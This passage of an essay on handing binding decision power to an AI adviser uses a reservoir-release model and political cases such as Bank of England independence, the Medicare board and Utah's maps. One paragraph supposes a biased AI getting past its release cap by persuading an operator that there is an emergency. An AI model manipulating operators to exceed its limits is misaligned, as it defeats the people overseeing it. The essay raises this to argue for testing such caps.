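*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies an adviser that is truthful with some known probability and might otherwise say anything. The best response is to believe the advice fully within a certain range, and to treat more extreme advice as if it were at the nearest edge of that range. Officials who only partly follow a very alarming recommendation may therefore be behaving sensibly. Unfortunately, an inquiry will quote that same recommendation if the disaster it warned of happens.

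So binding authority cures suspicion when the bias is small and fairly well understood. When officials suspect a large bias and can't rule it out, binding authority removes their only protection, unless its limits are tight. Herrmann and colleagues reach much the same conclusion with a different argument. They prove that being willing to hand an agent every kind of decision requires near-perfect agreement with its values, while handing over one kind can make sense despite considerable disagreement.

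### What the model leaves out

The hydrologist and the authority meet only once in the model. In *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007), the person in charge deals with experts repeatedly and can build a reputation for keeping promises. If the bias is small, the best arrangement is to let the expert make any decision below a threshold. An authority could do this without a change in the law by following every recommendation for a release below a certain size and deciding the larger ones itself. It would get much of the benefit of binding authority, but only while officials valued that reputation more than correcting the latest release, and an official who plans to retire soon may not.

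The model also assumes that the cap cannot be broken. Herrmann and colleagues stress that an agent's "reach", the options open to it, may be wider than that of the people it acts for, and give sophisticated manipulation as an example. If the badly biased system could get round the 0.95 cap half the time, perhaps by persuading an operator that there was an emergency, the threshold would fall from 29 per cent to about 13 per cent. Testing whether the cap holds could therefore matter more than choosing its exact level.

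Another simplification is that the bias is the same in every situation. *Random Cap* (2026) calls this the more economically restrictive of its two main assumptions. An AI system might behave well in every ordinary spring and badly in the one storm unlike any in its training, so officials would learn less about its bias from ten good years than the model suggests.

Finally, the model leaves out any value people place on deciding for themselves. With b at 0.05, delegation up to the cap beats advice by about 0.014. If keeping the decision with someone they elected is worth more than that to people, they should keep it there, even though more releases will go wrong. Officials can also want to keep decisions for worse reasons. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) analyses managers who enjoy making decisions, and finds that those who know too little may fail to pass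 decisions down. It is hard to tell from outside whether an official is defending democratic control or enjoys making the decisions.

### Elections, lobbies and deadlock

Officials sometimes believe the advice but refuse to follow it because doing so could hurt their careers. *Dynamic Incentives and the Optimal Delegation of Political Power* (Eggertsson and Le Borgne, 2005) shows how this can happen even when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose a minister's private forecasts are right 70 per cent of the time and public opinion is right 60 per cent of the time. A minister who goes against public opinion and is wrong looks incompetent, while one who follows it and is wrong looks no worse than anyone else. The minister therefore follows public opinion and makes the right decision 60 per cent of the time instead of 70.

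An official whom voters can't remove has no such reason to follow popular opinion. Giving binding authority to an insulated body cures this problem, but voters then can't remove a bad official. In the model, society is always better off when politicians delegate, but they do so too seldom. Politicians are also less willing to delegate the more they gain personally from office, including through corruption, so the governments that most need the cure may be the least likely to choose it.

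Publishing the AI system's forecasts might be a less drastic cure, because the problem arises when the minister knows something that the public doesn't. But if people came to trust the forecasts, following them would become the safe choice for the minister, even when the minister knew that a broken gauge had made a forecast unreliable.

Publishing forecasts wouldn't cure time inconsistency, but binding authority would, as long as the government couldn't easily take it back.

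Lobbying can also justify binding authority, but the case made in *On the Optimal Allocation of Policy-Making* (Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet, 2024) is for an agency with a narrow mandate. In the paper's model, two parties take turns in power and may disagree with each other. Politicians may also be biased compared with the public, because lobbyists have captured them or because of time inconsistency. If the bias is large compared with the disagreement, society should give the policy to such an agency. The agency is useful because society can restrict what it does, not because it is more flexible than a legislature.

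A restriction on politicians lasts only if they want it to. Politicians who suffer from time inconsistency would like to keep a mandate that prevents high inflation, because they too are better off when people expect prices to be stable. But if politicians favour a lobby, both they and the lobby would gain from loosening the mandate later, so it isn't credible. Binding authority is therefore a weaker cure for lobbying than for inflation. It may also just hide the lobbying, because a farmers' union that can no longer telephone the official who controls the floodgates can still lobby whoever sets the value of a flooded house in the system's instructions.

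In other cases everyone accepts the advice but no one acts on it. Suppose three authorities each control a dam on the same river, and the town stays dry only if all three release water. Each authority loses 2 if it releases water and 5 if the town floods. All three would rather release together than have a flood. But an authority that releases while another holds back loses both amounts, 7 in total, so each may wait for the others until it is too late.

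A single binding order would solve this problem completely, and nobody would have reason to object. But a human coordinator could give that order instead of the adviser, or each authority could promise in advance to release if the other two did. An AI system would have an advantage only if the order had to come faster than people could agree on one.

Legislative deadlocks that look the same can have different causes. Dovis and colleagues cite research suggesting that a legislature that needs a large majority to act may delegate to an agency to break the gridlock. If the members all want to act but can't agree on who goes first, delegation cures the problem. If they are deadlocked because they want different things, Dovis and colleagues argue that inaction can be useful, because it stops whichever party is in power from imposing its own preferences.

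### Misjudging the machine

Officials may refuse good advice because they overrate their own judgement or distrust machines. Binding authority stops these mistaken refusals, but it also stops correct ones, such as when an official knows that the advice relies on a broken gauge.

Legislators deciding whether to give a system binding authority can misjudge it just as officials can. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) includes a model of people who overestimate how closely an AI system's choices will match their own, and shows how this can distort their decisions about whether to delegate. A legislature full of such people would delegate too much, while one that distrusted machines would delegate too little. An official who wrongly refuses a release gets one decision wrong, but a legislature's misplaced trust in a system affects every decision the system makes until somebody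 repeals the law. Officials' misjudgement is therefore a poor reason for binding authority unless the evidence for the system is much better than the evidence they were ignoring. It would be easier to show officials how often their own refusals have turned out to be right.

It can be useful for an adviser's views to differ somewhat from those of officials. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) finds that a decision-maker often does best to delegate to someone less certain about what to do, because a less certain person investigates more options. Officials would find it easier to trust an AI system trained to share their expectations, but that system might never consider an option they had overlooked.

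### Disagreement about goals

Suppose the officials and the AI system agree completely about the coming storm. Given what each group stands to lose, the best release for the town is 0.7 and the best for the farmers is 0.3. If the system has the town's goal, the farmers will say that it has a bias of 0.4. If an official sides with the farmers, the town will say that the official has a bias of -0.4. The model of the biased expert can't settle this argument, because it assumes that one release is right.

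Binding authority would end these refusals by deciding which side wins. It hides the disagreement, which comes back when somebody has to write the mandate or wants to change it. It can also make the conflict worse. While officials decide each release, the farmers may lose in March and win something in May. Under a fixed rule that favours the town, they lose every time, and their best hope is to get rid of the whole arrangement.

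Dovis and colleagues would leave a policy like this to the legislature when the parties are far apart relative to the politicians' bias. The governing party can then choose from only a few options unless the opposition agrees to another. Policy therefore responds slowly to small changes, but both sides can agree on a larger response after a severe shock. Their example is American transfer programmes, which hardly change in mild downturns but which Congress often expands with votes from both parties after a severe one, as it did in the 2020 pandemic.

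A legislature can also vote on the goal and delegate the rest, as it would with a limited mandate. It is much less reasonable to skip the vote and say that the officials who refused the advice failed to follow the evidence.

### Telling the causes apart

After a flood, all these causes look alike, because in each case the inquiry finds a recommendation and a refusal. An authority that wants to know why its officials refuse recommendations has to collect evidence before a flood happens.

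The most useful step is to separate what officials believe from what they value. Suppose a flood costs five times as much as a needless release of water. Releasing water is worthwhile when the chance of a big storm is above 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent. The system puts the chance at 25 per cent, but an official refuses to release any. If the official wrote down an estimate of 10 per cent after reading the forecast, the refusal makes sense given that belief, and the next question is why the official didn't trust the forecast. If the official wrote down 25 per cent, they accepted the forecast, and either they value the water more highly than the authority does or something else stopped them from acting on it.

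The authority could then ask the same official about an imaginary reservoir in another region, with the same costs but no local voters or donors. An official who would release the water there is probably responding to pressure at home, while one who would still refuse probably has different values. Officials risk little when they answer a hypothetical question, so the authority should compare their answers with what they do. The table lists the patterns that would suggest each cause.

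| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Suspicion of the adviser's aims | Officials reject advice that would benefit the adviser or its developer, but accept the same advice from another source |
| Election pressure | Refusals rise before elections and are rarer among officials who can't stand again |
| Time inconsistency | Officials support a rule in advance, then depart from it once other people have relied on it |
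| Lobbying | Refusals follow donations and meetings, and help small groups at the expense of large ones |
| Failure to coordinate | Officials say they would act if others did, and they do act where one body controls everything |
| Overconfidence or distrust of machines | Officials' own forecasts do worse than the system's, or they follow identical advice more often when they think a person wrote it |
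| Disagreement about goals | Officials accept the forecast and refuse anyway, before and after elections, and say openly what they are protecting |

No single row is decisive. Farmers may donate to a politician because the politician already agrees with them, so refusals that follow donations could reflect shared values instead of influence. Elections may also fall in the season when water is scarcest. Changes that affect only one cause can help identify which is at work, such as a new limit on donations or a reform that puts three dams under one authority. If refusals fall sharply after the dams merge, the officials were probably waiting for each other.

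Most authorities would also find that officials ignore advice for several reasons. Suppose officials refused the system's advice 20 times, 12 times because they doubted the forecast, 5 because they put the farmers first and 3 because they were worried about an election. A law that gave the system control of the gates would stop all 20 refusals. Publishing the system's record might stop most of the 12 caused by doubt, while still allowing the 5 made for the farmers, which voters may want to keep. Interviews after the flood are the weakest way to get such numbers, because by then every official has a reason to say that the forecast looked doubtful.

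## What governments have done after their experts were ignored

In the reservoir scenario, officials ignore good advice, a town floods, and people demand that the adviser take over. This has not yet happened with an AI system, but governments have long ignored human experts, and some later gave experts binding authority. Politicians mostly gave up decisions that had become politically damaging to make, and anger about the ignored advice usually played little part. The politicians who gave up these decisions were often not the ones who had ignored the advice.

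### The Chancellor and the Governor

In September 1992 currency traders forced the pound out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which had tied its value to other European currencies. The government then needed another way to convince people that it would keep inflation low. *The Threadneedle Street stitch-up* (Symonds, 1994) reports that the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Norman Lamont, thought politicians couldn't be trusted with interest rates and wanted to make the Bank of England independent. The prime minister, John Major, wasn't interested. Lamont settled for making policy more open, which included letting the Bank publish its own report on inflation.

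His successor, Kenneth Clarke, went further in April 1994 and began publishing the minutes of his monthly meetings with the Bank's Governor, Eddie George, about six weeks after each one. He did so on the recommendation of a parliamentary committee, as he says in Hansard's *Bank of England Governor*. Clarke still set the interest rate, but the public could now see when he had rejected the Bank's advice.

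The first minutes revealed a disagreement from that February. Clarke had wanted to cut the rate by half a percentage point. George "strongly advised against" a cut because it risked higher inflation and a loss of credibility, but he eventually accepted a quarter-point cut, which was partly a compromise, according to The Independent's *Bank wins victory for openness* (1994). By November 1996 the two men had had two more significant disagreements, and the economist Gavyn Davies compared their records in *Governor leads Chancellor by two goals to one* (1996).

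| Date | The Governor's advice | The Chancellor's decision | Who Davies thought was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | Keep the rate at 5.5% | Cut it to 5.25% | The Governor |
| From May 1995 | Raise the rate from 6.75% to 7.25% | Keep it at 6.75% | The Chancellor |
| June 1996 | Keep the rate at 6% | Cut it to 5.75% | The Governor |

After the 1994 cut, economic growth rose above 4 per cent, and Clarke had to raise the rate by half a point in September. In 1995 the economy slowed, as Clarke had expected, and George dropped his request by the end of July. Clarke raised the rate again in the autumn of 1996, which Davies took as an admission that the June cut had been a mistake.

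Davies called his scoring subjective. He judged the June 1996 decision after only five months, although the Bank's advice was about inflation 18 to 24 months ahead. He also had doubts about 1995. Eighteen months after that dispute began, inflation was still well above the 2.5 per cent target, as George had feared. Clarke was right about the slowdown, but George may have been right about the target, so the verdict depends partly on how much one cares about each.

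According to Davies, most people thought Clarke had usually been right. Davies suspected that few of them really shared the goal of keeping inflation below 2.5 per cent, or that they were unwilling to lose any output for it. If Davies was right, there was little public demand to let the Bank decide.

Financial markets reacted much more harshly to the February 1994 cut. By the next monthly meeting, the pound had fallen by 2 per cent and government bond prices had dropped too. Symonds concluded that it was now "almost inconceivable" that a Chancellor would force through a cut that the Governor thought risky, but Clarke did so in June 1996. Davies thought that publishing the minutes had still made a difference, because without them Clarke could easily have left the rate alone in the months before the election. Clarke instead raised it, partly to avoid trouble with George.

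It also embarrassed Clarke in April 1994, when an MP used the minutes to accuse him of calling the recovery robust in public and feeble in private. Clarke replied that this "bizarre use of the minutes" explained why people had been so cautious about openness (Hansard, 1994).

Labour won the election in May 1997. Four days after taking office, the new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Under the arrangement described in Bank of England (1997), the government would choose the inflation target, which Brown set at 2.5 per cent, and a committee of nine would vote on the rate. If inflation strayed more than a percentage point from the target, the Governor would have to explain why in an open letter. The government could give the Bank instructions in extreme economic circumstances, but only for a limited period and with Parliament's approval. The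 committee first changed the rate in June, months before Parliament expected to pass the law. Until the law passed, the Bank had real but not formal authority over interest rates.

### How much the overrides mattered

The overrides probably helped the case for the Bank's independence. In his letter to the Governor, Brown cited Labour's promise to free monetary policy from "short-term political manipulation". Clarke's disputes with George were the most visible recent cases of a politician setting interest rates against advice. The minutes had also given the Bank a public record, which Davies thought was good.

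But Lamont had wanted the Bank to be independent before any of the three disputes. In June 1994, after only the first of them, Symonds predicted that a "canny Labour leader" could outdo the Conservatives on inflation by promising independence. Clarke, the Chancellor who had overruled the Bank, never gave up the power to do so. His successor gave it up just after taking office, when he had more to gain than Clarke from people believing that he would keep inflation low.

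The timing suggests another motive. At their only monthly meeting, Brown and George agreed to raise the rate to 6.25 per cent. Some of the biggest lenders immediately raised their mortgage rates, adding £13 a month to the cost of a typical £50,000 loan, and most commentators expected more increases, according to The Independent. Brown was giving away a decision that was about to make whoever took it unpopular. Avoiding that unpopularity may not have been his reason, but it would have made the handover easier.

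Clarke's overrides may have sped up independence, but it is hard to argue that they caused it. The need for credibility after 1992 and a change of government look more important.

### The Medicare board that never met

Medicare is the American government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people. An expert commission, MedPAC, advises Congress on it, and Congress has often ignored its advice on how to save money. The savings would usually have come from a well-organised group such as hospitals or insurers.

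Politicians rather than the public pushed for a stronger body. In 2008 Tom Daschle, a former Senate leader, proposed a health board modelled on the Federal Reserve, and in 2009 President Obama sent Congress a plan for a council on Medicare payments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017), the hope was that appointed experts with long terms could resist lobbyists and make "hard decisions". Congress created the IPAB in 2010 as part of Obama's health reform. The president was to appoint its 15 members with the Senate's approval.

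The board's proposals were default-binding recommendations. Each year, Medicare's chief actuary would compare the expected growth in spending per person, averaged over five years, with a target. The target was at first the average of general and medical inflation, and later the growth of the economy per person plus one percentage point. If spending was growing faster than the target, the board had to propose savings. According to KFF's *FAQs* (2017), savings taking effect from 2018 would equal the gap or 1.5 per cent of Medicare spending, whichever was smaller. With a target of 3.2 per cent, the board would have to save 0.8 per cent if spending was growing by 4 per cent, and 1.5 per cent if it was growing by 6 per cent.

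The board was to send its proposal to Congress in January, and committees had until 1 April to approve it or write an alternative that saved as much. On 15 August the health secretary had to start carrying out the board's proposal unless Congress had passed a law to replace it. The Senate could waive the savings requirement only with the votes of three-fifths of its members, normally 60, so in theory 41 senators could block an alternative that saved less.

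This commitment was weaker than it looked, because each chamber of Congress can change its own procedures. At the start of each new Congress from 2013, the House voted not to apply the board's special procedures. But the law still required the health secretary to act on 15 August, so the House could not remove the default this way.

Congress had also restricted what the board could propose. It could not:

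- ration care
- raise taxes or the premiums people paid
- make patients pay a larger share of their costs
- restrict benefits or change who qualified for them

Until 2020 the board also couldn't cut payments to hospitals or hospices, but it could cut payments to private insurance plans, prescription drug plans, nursing homes, dialysis centres and ambulance services, among others. This is a fairly good example of legislators keeping the biggest choices about who gets what, as Paul Tucker would want. But it left the board with a small job. Congress's budget office originally expected savings of $15.5 billion over the first five years, or about 0.4 per cent of Medicare spending.

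The board never proposed anything. No president nominated any members, and Medicare spending grew more slowly than expected, so the actuary's calculation never triggered the process. A doctor who feared lower payments sued, arguing that Congress had given the board too little guidance, but the courts dismissed the case because any harm was still hypothetical.

Leaving the seats empty wouldn't have prevented cuts, because the health secretary, by 2017 a member of President Trump's cabinet, would then have had to write the proposals. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, introduced a bill to abolish the board, called the Protecting Medicare from Executive Action Act. Many Republicans had opposed the board from the start. The House voted by 307 to 111 to abolish the board in November 2017, and Congress did so in 2018. The budget office had estimated that abolishing the board would raise Medicare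 spending by $17.5 billion by 2027.

A legislature may abolish an expert body before that body has made a single decision, as Congress did with the board. Congress had made it hard to reduce the savings, but it could still abolish the board. The abolition is not evidence of whether the board's decisions would have been good.

### Closing military bases

Congress had already used a similar arrangement with much more success. The Pentagon wanted to close bases it no longer needed, but members of Congress protected the ones in their own districts. A 1977 law required lengthy studies and notice before any large closure, and hardly any major bases closed over the next decade. In 1988, under pressure from the Pentagon and from legislators who wanted to save money, Congress let an independent commission choose which bases to close. Congress authorised further rounds of closures in 1991, 1993, 1995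 and 2005.

In the later rounds, the Pentagon proposed a list of bases to close or shrink, and the commission revised it. The president then accepted or rejected the whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress voted down the whole list within 45 days. Congress never did, and the commission closed or shrank many bases that Congress would have protected if it had considered them one by one.

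The all-or-nothing vote matters because it changes who has a reason to object. Suppose a list closes bases in 30 of the 435 congressional districts. The 30 members who represent them will vote against it, but the other 405 lose nothing and may be relieved. Nearly every district has nursing homes and dialysis patients, so a list of Medicare cuts would give almost every member a reason to object. This is probably the main reason the base-closure scheme survived and the Medicare scheme didn't.

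The closure commissions were also temporary. Each round needed new permission from Congress and covered only one list of closures. When the Pentagon asked for another round in the 2010s, Congress refused.

### Utah's electoral maps

Utah voters tried to bind their legislature in 2018 by approving Proposition 4, which banned drawing electoral districts to favour a party and created an independent commission to propose maps. The legislature could still reject the commission's maps, but it had to publish its reasons, and its own maps had to meet the same standards. In 2020 the legislature replaced Proposition 4 with a law that made the commission purely advisory, according to KSL's *Utah Supreme Court*.

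Utah's redistricting commission presented 12 maps in November 2021, including three for the state's seats in Congress. The legislature passed its own congressional map instead within ten days, according to Ballotpedia's *Redistricting in Utah ahead of the 2026 elections*. That map split Salt Lake County, which has the most Democratic area in the state, among four districts. Republicans won all four in 2022 and 2024.

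The League of Women Voters and other plaintiffs sued. In July 2024 Utah's supreme court ruled that overriding Proposition 4 had probably violated the voters' constitutional rights. In August 2025 District Judge Dianna Gibson struck down the map and restored Proposition 4. The legislature offered a new map in which all four districts still leaned Republican, but Gibson imposed a different one. The supreme court dismissed the legislature's appeal in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Supreme Court Rejects GOP Bid to Halt New Congressional Map* (2026).

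Utah used the judge's map in November 2026, and a Democrat, Ben McAdams, won one of the four seats. He led by 72 per cent to 25 in early returns, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah will again have a Democrat in Congress* (2026). A petition to put the repeal of Proposition 4 on the ballot has failed, but the legislature has passed a law that lets a panel of three judges take over some constitutional cases. The plaintiffs want to block that law. The supreme court heard arguments about the panels in October and had not ruled by 4 December, according to KSL's *Utah Supreme Court justice who signed Proposition 4 repeal petition*.

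Republicans also lost their supermajority in the state legislature, the first time since 1998 that they had not won one in both chambers. The Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said the national mood played an enormous part but that ignoring voters on redistricting had contributed. If legislators override ballot measures too often, he warned, "the people will take that authority away from you", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Ignoring voters on redistricting led to GOP's big Utah Legislature loss* (2026). Cox also mentioned data centres and public employees' bargaining rights, so it is hard to say how many votes redistricting changed.

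Of these cases, this one is closest to the reservoir scenario, because politicians ignored an expert body and voters may have punished them for it at an election. But a judge eventually made the binding decision, and the legislature had ignored the voters as well as the commission. The voters complained that politicians were choosing their own electorates, not that the commission drew better maps.

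### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain's Climate Change Committee has kept a good deal of influence without binding power. Under a 2008 law, it recommends carbon budgets, which limit the country's emissions over five-year periods, and the government sets them about twelve years in advance. In 2011, when the government was cutting public spending, ministers considered ignoring the committee's advice on the fourth budget but eventually decided not to, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *The democracy seesaw*.

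The duty to explain any departure from the advice probably helped, since ministers could not quietly choose a weaker limit. The long delay may have helped just as much, because a minister who accepts a strict limit on emissions twelve years from now will probably have left office by the time it applies. The policies needed to meet the limit cost money and lose votes much sooner, and the committee has repeatedly complained that governments haven't adopted enough of them. A duty to explain seems better at getting governments to make promises than to keep them. Interest rates have the same problem, which is why reform went beyond publishing minutes to making the central bank independent.

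### When parties give up the premiership

Politicians sometimes give up control of much more than a single policy. In a technocratic government, the prime minister comes from outside the political parties and is often an economist or a judge. The economist Mario Monti became Italy's prime minister in November 2011, when the country was struggling to borrow at rates it could afford.

In *Dodging the bullet*, Wratil and Pastorella (2018) studied 469 government formations in 29 European democracies from 1977 to 2013 to find out when parties let a technocrat become prime minister. They argue that a party with a chance of winning the premiership will give it up only in a crisis, when governing would lose it many votes and leave it little chance to carry out its own policies. A technocrat can take the blame for painful decisions while the parties try to recover their credibility. Political scandals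 and recessions made technocratic prime ministers more likely. Powerful presidents, fragmented parliaments and deep divisions between parties had no independent effect.

*Technocratic Governments* (Pastorella, 2016) describes an earlier version of this analysis, with a slightly different sample of 473 government formations in 30 countries. Of these formations, 26, or about 1 in 18, produced a technocratic prime minister. For each formation, the analysis recorded whether a major scandal had occurred since the previous formation and whether the economy shrank that year.

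A scandal multiplied the odds of a technocratic prime minister by about seven, and a recession multiplied them by about three. For the average government formation, a scandal raised the probability by about 8 percentage points and a recession by about 5. These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on only 26 technocratic governments. Given its standard error, the scandal estimate is consistent with multiplying the odds by anything from two to about 25, and the effect of a recession could be close to zero. Pastorella also warns that some third factor may cause both the crises and the technocratic governments.

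The analysis also found that technocratic governments tend to follow one another. The baseline chance that the government right after a technocratic one would also be technocratic was about 23 per cent, and this chance fell below 10 per cent after three party governments in a row. This may be because politicians get used to the arrangement, or because the underlying problems last.

The analysis links technocratic government to crises, but it doesn't show that ignored advice leads to technocratic government, because it didn't record whether governments had ignored their experts. Bad economic decisions made against advice could cause a recession that brings in a technocrat, but so could a collapse in exports that no adviser had foreseen.

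A technocratic prime minister also has less job security than a central bank governor. Parliament can usually vote the government out, so the parties that give up the job keep the power to end the arrangement. That must make the job easier to offer.

### Which decisions politicians give away

Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, whose work on which tasks suit politicians appeared earlier, have also studied which tasks politicians prefer to give away. *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (2005) assumes that politicians want to win elections with as little effort as possible, or while collecting as many private benefits as possible. It also assumes that voters know who is responsible for each task and judge politicians only on the ones they keep.

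Politicians in this model always keep the power to redistribute, because they can use it to build a majority. Suppose there are three voters, and a challenger would produce benefits worth 6 but can't credibly promise them to anyone in particular, so each voter expects 2. An incumbent who produces only 4 can match that for a majority by giving 2 each to two voters and nothing to the third. Putting an official in charge of redistribution would take this advantage away from the incumbent.

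Cautious voters tend to prefer a politician they know to one they don't. This advantage shrinks on risky tasks, where luck has a large influence on the results and voters learn less about the incumbent's ability. Politicians therefore have a reason to keep safer tasks and leave risky ones to officials, who will take the blame if things go wrong. But the model also gives politicians a reason to keep risky tasks, because they can blame bad luck for poor results. When luck plays no part, they lose that excuse and have to work harder. The model therefore predicts only that fear of blame makes politicians more willing to give away risky tasks, and some may still prefer to keep them.

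Lobbying can make politicians more or less willing to hand decisions to officials. When rival industries compete for favours, as in trade policy, politicians can collect campaign contributions from all of them and want to keep control. They gain little when one powerful lobby can dictate terms, and may then be happy to let officials deal with it.

This theory fits most of the cases. Congress gave away the choice of which bases to close because that choice made enemies. Brown gave away the risky task of setting interest rates just as they were going up. Utah's legislators kept control of the electoral maps, which may be the most valuable thing a politician can control. Medicare payments involve many competing groups with money to spend on campaigns, so it isn't surprising that Congress wanted control of the payments back.

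Technocratic governments fit less well, because they decide on taxes, pensions and public spending, which Alesina and Tabellini expected politicians to keep. Monti's government, for example, passed a severe pension reform within weeks of taking office. The two theories can probably be reconciled, because control over redistribution wins support only while there is something to hand out. In a deep recession, the prime minister mostly has to choose who will be worse off, which loses votes. Politicians might then give away the power they fought to keep a few years earlier.

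Both theories suggest that governments won't always delegate where experts decide better. Alesina and Tabellini point out that politicians' reasons for delegating have little to do with what would be best for society. Voters can't easily correct this, because they have no reason to vote out a politician for delegating the wrong tasks if they expect the challenger to do the same.

### When ignored advice leads to binding authority

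The cases differ in who wanted the change, what consequences politicians faced for ignoring the advice, and whether they ever gave up the power to decide.

| Case | Who pushed for change | Cost of ignoring the advice | Did those who ignored it give up the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Some MPs, then a new government | A weaker pound within weeks | No, their successors did |
| Medicare | The president and some senators | Higher spending over many years | Yes, then took it back |
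| Military bases | The Pentagon and some legislators | Money spent on unnecessary bases | Yes, for one list at a time |
| Utah's maps | Voters | A lawsuit, and perhaps seats | No, a judge overruled them |
| Carbon budgets | Parliament, before there was any advice to ignore | Having to explain themselves | No, but they mostly followed it |

The public did not conclude in any of the five cases that the experts had been right and should therefore decide. It seems to matter more whether politicians would be better off giving up the decision. They are most likely to be better off when the decision mostly brings blame, or when a new government needs people to believe its promises. It also helps if politicians can define the task narrowly, as they did with an inflation target or a list of bases. An ignored adviser is in a stronger position if someone else, such as a bond trader or a court, can penalize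 politicians for ignoring the advice.

But most of these cases are famous because somebody proposed or created a new power, so they may exaggerate the importance of ignored advice. Suppose politicians ignored their experts in 100 areas of policy and followed their advice in another 100, and later gave the experts the decision in 5 areas of each group. Someone who studied only those 10 delegations would find that politicians had ignored advice before half of them and might see a pattern, even though delegation was just as common where politicians had followed the advice.

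In many other cases, governments ignored their experts and still didn't give them binding authority. In September 2020 the British government's scientific advisers recommended a short lockdown to slow the spread of Covid-19. Ministers chose milder measures, infections kept rising, and England went into a longer lockdown in November. Ministers had publicly ignored advice on a matter of life and death, with serious consequences, but Parliament didn't give the advisers the power to order lockdowns. Ministers still had to weigh deaths against jobs and schooling, and few people wanted epidemiologists to make that choice alone.

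Wratil and Pastorella's analysis largely avoids this problem because it includes the hundreds of times when parties kept the premiership. The five case histories cannot replace a similar study of ignored advice, which would have to start with a list of warnings, including the wrong ones, and then follow what happened to each adviser's powers.

### What this implies for an AI adviser

If AI advisers follow the same path, one flood will rarely be enough to give a system control of the gates. The river authority would probably begin by publishing the system's recommendations. Its officials would then face some pressure to follow them, especially if refusing to release water had immediate consequences. Insurers could act as bond traders did in 1994, for example by raising premiums in the town as soon as officials rejected a recommendation. The officials would then have to justify their decision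 before the storm instead of afterwards.

The handover would be easiest for a new government that had never controlled the gates and had promised to keep politics out of flood control. Alan Blinder predicted that politicians would prefer to delegate decisions that bring blame. If he is right, the handover would also be easier in a drought than in a wet year before an election, when officials could hand out extra water.

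However, politicians may find it harder to shift blame to software than to people. Alesina and Tabellini assume that voters judge politicians only on the tasks they don't delegate. A base-closure commissioner could appear on television, defend a decision and take the abuse. If an AI system cuts off a farmer's water, the farmer may blame the minister who bought it. Politicians would then have less reason to delegate to AI than to a human commission, even if the system made better decisions.

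Human experts also have an advantage over AI systems because institutions already exist through which they can exercise authority. A government that wants to stop setting interest rates can give the job to a central bank, and one that does not trust its legislators to draw electoral maps can turn to a commission or a court. Ignored AI advice could therefore lead governments to give more power to people who are not politicians, with the AI system advising them instead.

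An AI system does have the clear advantage of building a record much faster. The Bank had three important disagreements with Clarke in about two and a half years, and people could still argue about who had won. A system that makes hundreds of checkable flood forecasts a year would give people far more to judge it by. A legislature that wanted to test binding authority could therefore start with small releases that come up every month. If it instead gave the system authority over a once-in-a-decade emergency, it might repeal that authority before the system had ever used it, as Congress did with the Medicare board.

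## Whether the public accepts experts and AI systems that decide

Voters did not demand expert rule before the Bank of England or the Medicare board got their powers, but people may accept an arrangement they never asked for. Researchers have tested this mainly with surveys and survey experiments, which measure whether people see an authority as legitimate, not whether it has the right to rule.

People generally like experts to prepare policies and carry them out, but are lukewarm about letting experts decide. They are much less favourable towards AI systems that decide, especially after hearing what could go wrong.

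### Experts who prepare, decide and carry out

In 2017 the political scientist Eri Bertsou ran a conjoint experiment with 7,357 people in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania. In such experiments, people choose between two options whose features vary at random. Researchers then compare how often people choose options with and without a feature to estimate how much it affects people's choices on average.

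Bertsou's options were processes for making policy on a single issue, each specifying who would draw up the policy, decide on it and carry it out. Independent experts, elected representatives or EU bodies could fill each role, and the decision could also go to a national referendum. The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance of people choosing a process when experts replaced elected representatives in one role.

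| Issue | Experts draw up the policy | Experts take the decision | Experts carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five issues together | +9 | No clear difference | +9 |
| Environment | +18 | +7.5 | +18 |
| Security | +10 | No clear difference | +12 |
| Immigration | +7 | No clear difference | +7 |
| Same-sex partnership | +6 | No clear difference | +5 |

On the fifth issue, which covered taxes, wages and pensions, respondents also showed no preference for experts making the decision. Bertsou had expected people to prefer that parliament decide, but only the Polish respondents did, by 8 points.

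The experiment found no general backlash against experts who decide, which is mildly encouraging for people who favour insulated bodies. But the average can be zero even when people disagree strongly. If 40 per cent of people would always choose the process in which experts decide, and another 40 per cent would always choose the one in which parliament does, the average would be the same as if nobody cared, yet giving experts the decision would anger two people in five. The experiment also left out limited mandates like the Bank of England's.

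It isn't clear why the environment is different. Bertsou expected people to accept experts more readily on technical subjects, but security is technical too. People may see climate scientists as more independent than other experts, or the problem as more urgent. This greater acceptance probably extends to flood forecasts, which are close to climate science, but it may not extend to decisions about sharing water between a town and its farmers.

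Experiments in single countries mostly agree. *Decision‐Making Preferences in Times of Crisis* (Várnagy, Novák and Badics, 2025) cites Italian research by Davide Vittori and colleagues, who found that expert-led decisions had no advantage over parliamentary ones, although consulting experts sometimes raised support. Parties do turn to technocrats in a crisis, mostly for their own reasons. Várnagy and colleagues tested whether a crisis also changes the public's preferences. In November 2022 they showed 1,200 Hungarians imaginary politicians who put experts, voters, their party or the public good first in an economic, social or environmental crisis. In all three kinds of crisis, respondents preferred politicians who listened to voters and had no clear preference about experts.

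### Ministers from outside politics

People are more favourable to experts who serve as ministers. In July 2021, Panel, Paulis and colleagues (*The Lure of Technocrats*, 2023) asked about 9,700 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom to choose between imaginary candidates for prime minister and four other ministerial posts. Expertise in the field raised a candidate's chance of being chosen for a specialised ministry by about 4 percentage points on average, but sharing the respondent's policy views mattered more.

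In Italy and Poland, candidates for prime minister lost more than 15 points if they promised to follow the parliamentary majority instead of their own expertise. The loss was around 5 points or less in France, Germany and Britain. People in those three countries also preferred candidates who would follow public opinion over those who would rely on their own expertise.

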